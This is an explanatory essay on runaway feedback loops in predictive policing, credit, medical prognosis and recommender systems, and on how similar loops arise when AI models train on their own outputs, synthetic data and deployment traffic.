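# What feedback loops in policing, credit and ranking teach about AI systems trained on data they help to generate

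## How a system comes to train on the results of its own decisions

In machine learning, a feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs change the data on which that system, or its successor, later trains. In textbook training, someone collects data and fits a model to it, and the model has no effect on the data produced afterward. That changes once people act on the model's predictions. A bank that follows a credit model gets repayment records only for the applicants it accepted, and a police force that follows a crime model finds crime mainly where it sent officers. When either retrains its model on those records, the new model's training data reflect the old model's predictions as well as actual repayment or crime.

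Some feedback loops correct an early mistake, while in others an initial difference or error grows with each round, which is known as runaway feedback. Researchers on algorithmic fairness developed much of the theory by studying policing, lending, hiring and recommendation, where the systems are simple enough to describe in full. Large AI models now train in similar loops, learning from their own attempts at tasks, from conversations with their users, and from text that earlier models wrote. How far the older findings apply to these models depends on how each loop is built.

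### A patrol loop and its parts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) starts with a very simple feedback loop. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and visits one of them each day. The district is chosen at random, weighted by each district's share of the incidents logged so far. If A accounts for 60 percent of the log, the officer goes to A with a probability of 60 percent. If the officer comes across an incident there, it is added to the log, and the next day's choice uses the updated log.

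That is already a complete loop. The model is the running estimate of how crime divides between the districts. The decision is where to send the officer, and the observation is what the officer can see there. The label is the entry in the log, and retraining means adding one to a count.

Suppose the log starts with ten incidents for each district. The officer happens to go to A and records an incident. The tally is now eleven to ten, so the chance that the officer goes to A tomorrow rises to about 52 percent, although nobody has learned anything about B. Every entry in the log is true, but the log omits any incidents the officer would have found in B that day. Ensign and colleagues assume that an officer discovers crime at exactly the real local rate, so their model includes no prejudice or sloppy recording.

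PredPol, a commercial product that Ensign and colleagues examine, models crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks. Each incident raises the expected rate nearby, and the effect fades with time. The model is elaborate, but its only input is recorded incidents. As Ensign and colleagues point out, it therefore predicts where incidents will be recorded rather than where crime will happen.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the same parts in a general form. A loan applicant, for example, has some real capacity to repay, θ, which no one can observe directly. The bank sees features x, such as a credit score. A learned function f turns x into a prediction ŷ, and a rule turns ŷ into a decision d, usually by approving the loan if ŷ is above a threshold. If the bank lends, it later observes an outcome y, repaid or not, and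 the pair (x, y) may join the data for the next round of training. If it rejects the applicant, it never observes y and has no pair to add.

Under the same framework, retraining alone does not create a feedback loop if new pairs join the training data whatever the decision was. A patrol model that used only residents' emergency calls would come close to meeting this condition, provided that patrols did not change how often people call. Data can also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the field, gives the example of a hospital whose patient population ages over the years. It calls this an exogenous shift and uses "endogenous" for changes that a deployed model causes, as when a triage system alters which patients turn up.

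### Where a system can touch its own data

Pagan and colleagues distinguish five feedback loops by the part of the pipeline that the decision feeds back into, and they checked this scheme against 24 papers. Three groups of loops are enough for comparing decision systems with AI training: those that change which cases the system sees, those that change what goes into the record about a case, and those that change the people or the world behind the record. These groups also match the biases that Pagan and colleagues attach to each loop (representation, measurement and historical bias).

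In what Pagan and colleagues call an ML model feedback loop, only a positive decision produces a training example. Hiring tools learn only about the people the firm hired, and credit models only about the people who got loans. This is generally called selective observation. In a sampling feedback loop, the system's decisions affect who uses it in the first place. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a speech recogniser that works badly for non-native speakers. Those speakers stop using it, so new recordings come only from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for non-native speakers. The developer may not notice, because the people with complaints are no longer in the data.

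In an outcome feedback loop, the decision helps to cause the result that the model later learns from. For example, a bank judges an applicant risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the borrower defaults, the bank records the default simply as a fact about the borrower. A recorded outcome that the system helped to cause is called an endogenous label. In a feature feedback loop, the decision affects the model's inputs. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, while a rejected applicant's score gets neither update.

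An individual feedback loop changes θ itself, the true attribute that the data are meant to measure. A news recommender that keeps showing one side of a political question can shift what its readers think. Later data will record their new opinions quite accurately, so better measurement would not help.

The groups are not always distinct, and one lender can have all five loops at once. A high interest rate both gives a borrower a bad record and leaves them poorer. Some people also respond deliberately. For example, students study harder because a college has published its admission rule, or take exam coaching that raises only their scores. Pagan and colleagues call such loops adversarial, and admit that the literature is often unclear about whether the real quality or only its visible sign has changed.

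Pagan and colleagues showed in a simulation that not all of these loops make matters worse. Their simulated platform had 1,000 users in two groups, one item to recommend, and a simple model that decided who saw it.

- With a sampling loop, in which users who get no recommendation leave, the less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps, and stayed there.
- With a feature loop, the system began by underestimating one group's interest and had corrected the error after 50,000 steps, because each recommendation brought in accurate new information.
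- With a loop that recorded outcomes only for recommended users, predictions for the more interested group became accurate quickly. For the other group they took far longer, and improved only because noise in the data let a few of its members through.
- With an outcome loop, predictions moved away from users' true interest and settled at an error of about 0.2.

I would not read much into the sizes. The last figure is just the amount by which the simulation moved the outcomes (20 percent up or down), and the group shrinks in large part because a rule draws each newcomer in proportion to the current membership.

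The important result is that the same platform ends up skewed when the loop is closed at one point and corrected when it is closed at another.

For the same reason, Pagan and colleagues avoid sorting loops into "positive" and "negative". Engineers use those words for loops that amplify or dampen a disturbance, while other writers use them for good and bad results. It is more useful to ask whether the loop settles into a stable state, and whether anyone wants that state.

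### How AI models train

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which developers gather a very large body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model until it predicts each next token well. There is no loop if people wrote all the text before the model existed, but that is no longer the case. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which published its whole training process in *K2-Horizon* (2026), used about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data, which is training data written by a model. Four of the team's six models share a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens.

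After pretraining comes, among other things, reinforcement learning. The learner acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions; in a language model, the policy is the model itself, with its probabilities for each next token. Pretraining minimizes an average error over a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning maximizes

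J(π) = E[R], averaged over attempts that the policy π itself makes.

Training improves the policy π using data that π itself generates. Data from the current version is called on-policy data, and each update to π changes what the next batch will contain.

The reward can come from a verifier, a procedure outside the model that checks an output, such as the rules of a game, a unit test for a program or a proof checker. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained separate experts in five areas, including search and tool use. Each expert acted in an environment (a sandboxed computer, a search engine, a simulated user), a verifier scored the outcome, and the update made successful behaviour more likely. On the smallest model, however, reinforcement learning on mathematics caused what the team calls entropy collapse, in which a model's choices narrow until its attempts look much alike. The team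 responded by alternating mathematics with coding.

Developers often use human ratings for tasks that have no verifier. Raters usually compare two answers, A and B, to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns a score r such that the probability of a rater preferring A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce answers with high r. The raters are independent of the assistant, but the answers they compare often come from it, and r is only a guess for answers that no one has rated. When neither a verifier nor a rater is available, developers can use a majority-vote reward, which rewards the model for agreeing with its own most common answer.

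Company disclosures confirm that several of these channels operate at once. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists crawled web pages, interactions from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, and synthetic data from models that include GPT-5.4. OpenAI ticked "No" there for interactions with GPT-5.5 itself, so the loop presumably runs from earlier models to their successor. Anthropic (2026) names public web data, user data and synthetic data from other models among the sources for Claude Opus 5.5. Neither company gives the share of each source, so readers cannot tell how strong any of the loops is.

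### Matching the loops

The table pairs each AI training loop with the decision system it most resembles. "Cases", "record" and "world" are the three groups described above. Deployment traffic means the conversations, edits, clicks and ratings collected from users of a released model.

| AI training loop | Closest decision system | What the loop affects | What the likeness depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
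| Reinforcement learning on the policy's own attempts | Patrols that log crime only where they go | Cases | The policy rarely tries anything else |
| Rewards from a verifier | A lender at a fixed interest rate, who picks the borrowers but not whether they repay | Cases | No output can fool the check |
| Rewards from human ratings | College admission by an exam score that coaching can lift | Cases and record | Raters reward the look of quality |
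| Majority-vote reward | A risk tool that treats arrests as a measure of crime | Record | The model's errors agree with one another |
| Synthetic data from an earlier model | A hiring tool that learns only from people its predecessor chose | Cases, and the record if the model also writes the answers | Little outside checking or fresh data |
| Pretraining on a web that contains AI-written text | A news recommender that shifts its readers' opinions and then learns from them | World, and through it cases | Model text makes up a large part of the crawl |
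| Retraining on deployment traffic | A speech recogniser that loses the speakers it serves badly | Cases, record and world | Users leave, or adapt to the model |

Model collapse belongs in the row on web text. It is the loss of rare content, and then of quality, when models train repeatedly on earlier models' output.

In practice, the loops in different rows affect each other. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (Darbari, Salavati and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that runs a telephone network. The agent retrieves a procedure from a shared library and follows it to change a setting, which alters the network's measurements. Engineers then tune a fault detector on those measurements, the detector's explanations change what another agent cites, and the citations go back into the library. The paper is a research proposal and the case is an illustration, but it shows why a fault in such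 a system could be hard to trace to one loop.

A resemblance in the table supports a lesson about an AI loop only if the conditions that produce that lesson in the decision system also hold in the loop. The patrol model has three such conditions: an unvisited district adds nothing to the log, a visit that finds nothing leaves the tally unchanged, and no outside record enters. Reinforcement learning shares the first, since a policy gets no reward for an action it did not take. It often lacks the second, because common methods compare each attempt with an average, so a poor result makes the actions behind it less likely. Whether the third holds depends on the source of the reward. One can expect a policy to miss good options that it never tries, but the patrol model gives no reason to expect it to favour an option merely because it tried that option first. The narrowing in the K2 Team's smallest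 model therefore needs a separate explanation.

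## Policing and lending systems that see only where they look

In the patrol loop, selective observation means that the log can gain entries only from the district the officer visits. The log records incidents but not visits, so the model cannot distinguish a district with no incidents from one the officer did not visit.

### How a one-point difference attracts every patrol

Ensign and colleagues work out the consequences by modelling the log as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a logged incident, and its colour shows the district. They choose each day's district by drawing a ball at random, then put the ball back.

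When both districts have the same crime rate, the balls should split evenly, but A's share settles at a random value from a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, where n_A and n_B are the starting counts. If each district starts with ten balls, about two runs in three end with A holding between 39 and 61 percent. If each starts with one, every split is equally likely. Running the model longer does not correct this, because the early finds determine where most of the later visits go. In a related result, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, report that a model of PredPol's type produced biased feedback loops even when they scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells.

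Now suppose that a visit to A finds an incident 10 percent of the time and a visit to B 11 percent. B's fair share of patrols is 11/21, or about 52 percent. But the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

0.11 n_B / (0.10 n_A + 0.11 n_B),

which means that the odds on B among new balls are always 1.1 times the odds on B in the urn. New entries lean further toward B than the log does, and the log follows them. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with every patrol, with probability 1.

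The proof concerns the long run, and the drift is very slow when the rates are this close. If A and B start with ten balls each and random variation is ignored, B would hold only about 61 percent of the log after 66 years of daily patrols. The drift is much faster where the gap is wider and incidents are more frequent.

### Oakland's drug records

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crimes recorded by the police in Oakland, California. It also estimated drug use across the city from a national health survey, and found that the estimated rate varied little between neighbourhoods. But drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas, were about 200 times as common as elsewhere.

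They ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted who lived in the places it flagged. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates. This first run had no feedback loop. The algorithm used the existing police records, so the disparity came from earlier policing.

In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac increased the number of observed crimes by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the extra crimes into later predictions. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would occur in the places it had already targeted. Because Lum and Isaac assumed the 20 percent figure, the direction of this result matters more than its size.

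Ensign and colleagues used the same data in their urn model. The region with the most recorded drug incidents started with 609 balls, the next with 379, and a region picked at random with 7. The estimated true rates were much closer together, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. In proportion to those rates, the top region should get 56.7 percent of patrols when paired with the second region, and 61.0 percent when paired with the random one. Each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Over 1,000 simulated days, the top region's share rose to 100 percent in both pairings.

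Real systems also receive reports from residents. These arrive regardless of where officers are, so they can supply data that does not depend on the deployed model. When reported and discovered incidents count equally, the formula of Ensign and colleagues puts the top region's share at about 60 percent instead of 56.7 percent. If reports get only a tenth of the weight, the share is about 78 percent. A modest flow of reports therefore limits the error and prevents runaway feedback, but some error remains as long as discovered incidents are counted without correction.

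Those figures assume that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues suspect that this assumption makes their result look better than it should. Lum and Isaac point out that people's willingness to call the police depends partly on how much they trust them. A district whose residents rarely call would look safer than it is, even without a feedback loop.

### Dividing by visits

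The urn gives the wrong result because it compares incident counts instead of incidents per visit. The table shows how the two measures differ over 1,000 days when A gets 90 percent of the patrols and B has slightly more crime.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Days patrolled | 900 | 100 |
| Chance that a visit finds an incident | 10% | 11% |
| Incidents logged | 90 | 11 |
| Share of those incidents dropped | 90% | 10% |
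| Incidents kept | 9 | 9.9 |

By raw count, A appears to have 89 percent of the crime. Dividing each count by the number of visits recovers the true rates of 10 and 11 percent. Ensign and colleagues reach the same ratio by discarding data. The department drops 90 percent of the incidents its officers discover in a district that gets 90 percent of patrols, and 10 percent of those they discover in a district that gets 10 percent.

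Survey statisticians usually keep every record and weight it by 1/p, where p is the record's chance of entering the sample (the Horvitz–Thompson estimator). Here that gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 11/0.1 = 110 for B. Dropping records wastes data, but a police department can do it without access to the vendor's code, since it changes only the software's input. Ensign and colleagues tested dropping records on PredPol in 300 simulated years. Patrol shares varied wildly from run to run until the correction was applied, after which they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right ratio. Residents' reports should not go through the same filter, because patrols did not determine whether they arrived.

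Weighting cannot correct for a district that officers never visit. Its probability p of appearing in the data is zero, so the weight 1/p is undefined, and there are no records to weight. The district is outside the support, the set of cases for which p is greater than zero.

Very rare visits are nearly as bad. A district with 1 percent of the patrols gets ten visits in 1,000 days. If each visit has a 10 percent chance of finding an incident, there is a 35 percent chance that officers find nothing. Each incident they do find counts as 100 in the estimate, so any single estimate is close to useless even though the estimates are right on average.

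The practical remedy is to guarantee every district some patrols and to record how many it got. In the simulations by Ensign and colleagues, this happens almost automatically because a lottery decides which district officers visit. If a department sends officers only to the districts at the top of a ranked list, the system gives those further down no chance of a patrol. Officers may still pass through them on other business, but correcting the data then requires a record of how often they do.

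### Drug crime and burglary

One objection is that all of this evidence comes from simulations. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, noted that Lum and Isaac did not use PredPol's actual predictions for any police force. It also reported that independent studies are scarce because vendors have not released their raw data. Another objection is that PredPol does not predict drug crime.

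Lum's reply to the second point appears in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). She explained that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys measure it independently of the police, and that they meant their argument to apply to any crime records that represent some areas better than others. She added that their data included incidents that did not lead to an arrest. The loop in the second simulation would appear even if their estimates of drug use were wrong, because it depends only on police finding more crime where they are sent.

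Lum is right about the mechanism, but her answer doesn't establish how strong it is for other crimes. Burglary victims often call the police, while hardly anyone reports drug possession. A model trained on burglary reports therefore gets most of its data from the public rather than from patrols, and in the urn model that keeps the error small. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) similarly argue in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that most place-based systems use crimes that the public reports, so any loop would favour places where people call for help.

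### What the Los Angeles trial could detect

Brantingham and colleagues had data from a real deployment. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment, which ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day an algorithm and a human analyst separately marked boxes about 150 metres across where they predicted burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. Officers received one of the two sets, chosen at random, and did not know there were two kinds of map. The trial covered 510 days.

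At average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 percent with the analysts'. Only the first fall was statistically significant, and Brantingham and colleagues say the data are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. They also found that the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's maps and days with the analysts'. Total arrests in each division did not change significantly either, but arrests inside the boxes rose sharply.

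| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per reported crime, analysts | Arrests per reported crime, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger number of crimes in the algorithm's boxes, since arrests per crime were flat or lower. That is plausible, but the crime counts also come from police records. If officers recorded extra crimes because they were there, arrests per crime would look lower.

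This design could detect an immediate effect of the maps, such as officers arresting a different mix of people on algorithm days, but it was badly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Reports from both kinds of day went into the same police database. The algorithm trained on the previous 365 days of crime reports, and the analysts consulted recent reports too. If patrols gradually distorted the database, the distortion would have affected both sides of the comparison, and much of it would have cancelled out. Mohler and colleagues consider whether one day's patrol might influence the next day's crime, and cite evidence that deterrence lasts about two hours, but an entry in the database stays in the training data for a year.

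In Southwest, 97 percent of the algorithm's boxes appeared again the next day and 62 percent were still there after 30 days. For the analyst's boxes, the figures were 27 and 3 percent. Either a feedback loop or a lasting burglary problem in those places would produce this persistence. Mohler and colleagues suggest that future models include patrol times and locations, which would supply the missing count of visits.

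The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts rather than untargeted patrols, so it could not reveal a bias that the algorithm and analysts shared. It did not measure stops and searches, although only about 1.6 percent of the department's contacts with the public end in arrest. Brantingham and colleagues think a hidden rise in other contacts is unlikely, but they acknowledge that they lack the data to rule it out. They limit their conclusion to this model and these property crimes, and say that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or discretionary offences. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so independent replication is desirable, although the randomisation and published counts make the work easier to check than most vendors' claims.

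Police visits also make it hard to measure how accurate the predictions are. If an officer goes to a flagged box and no crime follows, either the prediction was wrong or the officer deterred the crime. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) therefore excluded every location that officers had visited. That left 23,631 predictions that PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021) made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. According to The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023), fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported.

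The Plainfield hit rate is below half a percent, but a low rate is normal for such small targets. In Southwest, on the 117 days when officers had the analyst's map, 46 crimes fell inside the algorithm's boxes, which officers had not seen. At 40 boxes a day, that is about one crime per hundred boxes, and those boxes covered three types of crime, whereas each Plainfield prediction covered one. In Plainfield, officers would have found little in most boxes, but the hit rate does not show whether another method would have done better.

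### Predictive policing in 2026

Companies still sell these systems. Spitler (2026), in *Fighting Pre-Crime?*, writes that police forces have bought the latest version of Gotham, Palantir's data platform, with assurances that it can pinpoint likely crime locations. The Atlas of Surveillance's *Worcester Police Department* entry lists the Massachusetts force as a user of SoundThinking's ResourceRouter. In February 2026, researchers at the University of South Florida and police in Sarasota began piloting crime forecasting to help plan patrols, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*. In July, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* called the results of predictive policing mixed and recommended that departments confirm their tools work.

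Some newer systems select people instead of places. A September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page describes a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial records and pass tips to local police, who pull drivers over. If what police found in those cars were fed back into the system that selects drivers, selective observation would be a worse problem than it is for burglary, because police find contraband only in the cars they search and usually no victim reports what was in the others.

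### Refused loans

Lenders have the same difficulty with refused applicants, and Ensign and colleagues list loans among the decisions their problem affects. But unlike the patrol log, a loan book records successes as well as failures. If a lender approves 20 people and 18 repay, it can calculate a repayment rate of 90 percent for the people it accepted, but it doesn't know how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

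As a result, lenders can correct the mistake of approving bad loans much more easily than the mistake of refusing good ones. Suppose a loan is worth making when the chance of repayment is at least 85 percent. If the model wrongly estimates a risky group's chance at 90 percent, the lender approves the loans, sees the defaults and lowers the estimate. But if it wrongly estimates a reliable group's chance at 80 percent, the lender refuses everyone in the group and gets no new repayment data on them, so the next model may repeat the error. The error need not grow, as it would in runaway feedback, but retraining alone will never remove it.

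Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference. One method uses the same inverse weighting as in policing. If a lender approves 20 of 100 applicants with similar credit scores and 18 repay, each approved applicant stands in for five people, so the lender estimates that 90 of the 100 would have repaid.

That estimate assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay. The assumption fails if a loan officer chose the 20 because they brought proof of savings that was never recorded in the data. If only 70 percent of the other 80 would have repaid, the true total is 74, but the lender could not detect the error from its own records.

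Weighting also requires some approvals at every score. If a lender refuses everyone below 600, it has no repayment data to weight for those applicants, just as police have no patrol data to weight for a district they never patrol. The lender can extend the repayment curve from higher scores, which assumes that the curve keeps its shape below the cutoff. It can also assign refused applicants an assumed default rate, but the new model then partly learns the lender's own guess. Credit bureau records may show how some refused applicants repaid other lenders, but those applicants passed another lender's screening and may have had different loan terms.

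A lender gets the most direct evidence about applicants its model would refuse by approving a small random sample of them. Because it knows each applicant's chance of approval, it can weight the results properly. It has to accept some extra defaults to get this information, and it learns only how applicants repay on the terms it offered.

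## Outcome labels that the system's own actions help to produce

A lender that approves a random sample of applicants fills the gaps in its repayment data, but the terms it sets still influence who repays. Suppose a borrower has an 8 percent chance of default at an interest rate of 10 percent, and a 12 percent chance at a rate of 18 percent because the payments are higher. If the lender's model predicts a 12 percent risk and the lender therefore charges 18 percent, such borrowers default at the predicted rate. If the model had predicted 8 percent and the lender had charged 10 percent, the default rate would have matched that prediction too. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduces its theory with a loan of this kind.

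A bank has no repayment label for an applicant it refuses. A loan made at a high interest rate does have a correct label, but the label is endogenous, meaning that it reflects the rate the bank chose as well as the borrower. Collecting more loans at the same rate does not separate the two effects. To separate them, the bank would have to charge similar borrowers different rates and compare how often they repay.

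Clicks depend on position in much the same way. Suppose 60 percent of visitors look at the first item in a list and 10 percent look at the tenth. Item A is first and item B is tenth, and 20 percent of the people who look at A click on it, compared with 30 percent for B. Out of 100 visitors, A gets 12 clicks and B gets 3. A model trained on clicks per visitor would rate A four times as highly as B and keep it first, even though people who look at B are more likely to click on it.

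In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and found that one model associated asthma with a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have taken away the care that made these patients appear low-risk.

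Each patient has two possible outcomes, Y₁ with the treatment and Y₀ without it, but the record contains only the outcome of the doctors' choice. A model trained on such records estimates outcomes under past practice. Even accurate estimates can therefore mislead people who use them to change that practice.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A prediction is self-defeating if acting on it makes the predicted outcome less likely, and self-fulfilling if acting on it makes that outcome more likely. Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example of each. When a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return. When a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If the hospital retrains both models on these records, the readmission model will underestimate the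 risk of patients who get no follow-up care, while the mortality model will seem to have been right.

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines self-fulfilling predictions about patients in a coma. If doctors expect a poor outcome and withdraw life support, the patient dies, even if they would have recovered with continued treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, as when the patient would have died anyway. The record shows a death in both cases. If doctors always withdrew treatment after a bad test result, the test would therefore appear almost perfectly accurate for those patients, however poor it was.

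A decision that changes one outcome label often leaves another missing from the data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to decide who may receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital withholds ECMO from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent, which rules out patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may then worsen because they no longer get the treatment. If ECMO improves over the years to the point where it could save them, the hospital will not find out, because none of its recent transplant patients received it.

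*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Lower weights help only if the data still contain enough similar cases that earlier decisions did not influence. Patients whom doctors treat despite a poor prediction may also differ from the rest in ways that nobody recorded, like the loan applicants who brought proof of savings.

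### How accuracy can rise while patients do worse

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that the usual checks on a medical model can miss this kind of harm. In their main example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because the side effects are severe. It decides to treat only patients with a good predicted chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours survive for less time, so the model gives them low scores and they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

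The example has no figures, so suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour and radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing kind.

| | Six-month survivors, slow tumours | Six-month survivors, fast tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow tumours get it | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

AUC is a standard measure of how well a model tells two groups apart. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the gap between the groups has widened.

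A useful model can look worse for the opposite reason. Suppose that without treatment 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. Doctors use the model to find the high-risk patients and give them a drug that halves their risk. That prevents 15 heart attacks. It also brings the two groups' risks closer together, so the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56, and a hospital that monitored only AUC might withdraw the model.

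A change in AUC can therefore be good or bad, depending on what doctors did before and whom they treat now, as van Amsterdam and colleagues explain.

| Whom doctors treat under the new policy | Whom they treated before | A rise in AUC means the policy was | A fall in AUC means it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
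| Patients at high predicted risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high predicted risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table works because the policy changes treatment for only one of two groups, so the AUC shows whether that group's outcomes improved or worsened. It assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that doctors previously treated everyone alike, and few hospitals meet both conditions. But in the same paper's simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 with treatment effects of ordinary size, which suggests that the problem does not require extreme conditions.

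Calibration is another common check. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40 percent chance of survival, about 40 percent survive. The radiotherapy model would fail this check after deployment, since it predicts 40 percent for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 percent now survive. The heart-attack model would also fail. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment has had no effect on outcomes, because either treatment did not change or it changed only where treatment makes no difference. Poor calibration can be a sign that a model had an effect, but it does not show whether the effect was good.

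They recommend measuring patient outcomes directly, ideally in a trial that randomly assigns which caregivers get the model. They also recommend models that predict the outcome under each available treatment. Such a model could estimate how a pneumonia patient with asthma would do at home, but building it requires either trial data or records that include everything that influenced the doctors' choices.

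### What popularity rankings do to popularity

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment on how displayed popularity affects success. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could play, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads.

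Downloads were more unequal in the worlds with visible counts, and the same song could succeed in one world and fail in another. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads than when it scattered them over a grid. Quality, measured by how often people downloaded a song when they saw no counts, still had some influence. The best songs seldom flopped and the worst seldom became hits, but the results for the others varied widely. A company with data from only one world could easily have mistaken its chart for a fair measure of taste.

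The music site only counted downloads, whereas Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated personalised recommenders in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They retrained these systems on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. Users' behaviour became more alike, but users got no more value from what they chose. The researchers could see the lost value because they had set the users' preferences themselves. A real platform's click log would not show it.

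In both studies, a ranking changes what people choose. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), by Jiang and colleagues, models a case in which recommendations also change what people want. The system "degenerates" when a user's interests move to extremes, and a perfectly accurate recommender often makes this happen quickly. Showing some items at random slows degeneration, as does a growing pool of items. The best remedy in the analysis combines constant random exploration with a pool that grows at least linearly. These are mathematical results about a model of interest. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real interests are hidden, so a platform would need a good proxy to tell whether its users' interests were drifting.

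### When retraining settles down

In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that appear when a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining then means

θ_next = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ_current).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data generated while it is in use returns the same model. This means that no other model would have predicted that data better.

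In the paper's example, there are two kinds of people, and without any influence from the model, an outcome occurs for 70 percent of one kind and 30 percent of the other. Each prediction shifts the true chance by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50 percent. A model that starts by predicting 50 percent for everyone next predicts 70 and 30. Those predictions move the true rates to 74 and 26, and the following round gives 74.8 and 25.2. The process settles at 75 and 25, where the predictions match the outcomes.

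The general condition for this to happen is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by a given amount. γ describes how steeply the loss curves upward around its minimum, which makes the best model unique. β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, less than 0.1 percent of the initial distance remains after ten rounds. If any of the requirements fails, retraining may never settle.

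Decisions based on a cutoff can break the condition, because a tiny change in a prediction can change what happens to a person. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. In Wisconsin, the likelihood of graduation jumped at the threshold. The pneumonia case could be similar. If the model rates asthma patients as low-risk, the hospital sends them home and more of them die. The next model then rates them as high-risk, so they go to intensive care and their death rate falls again.

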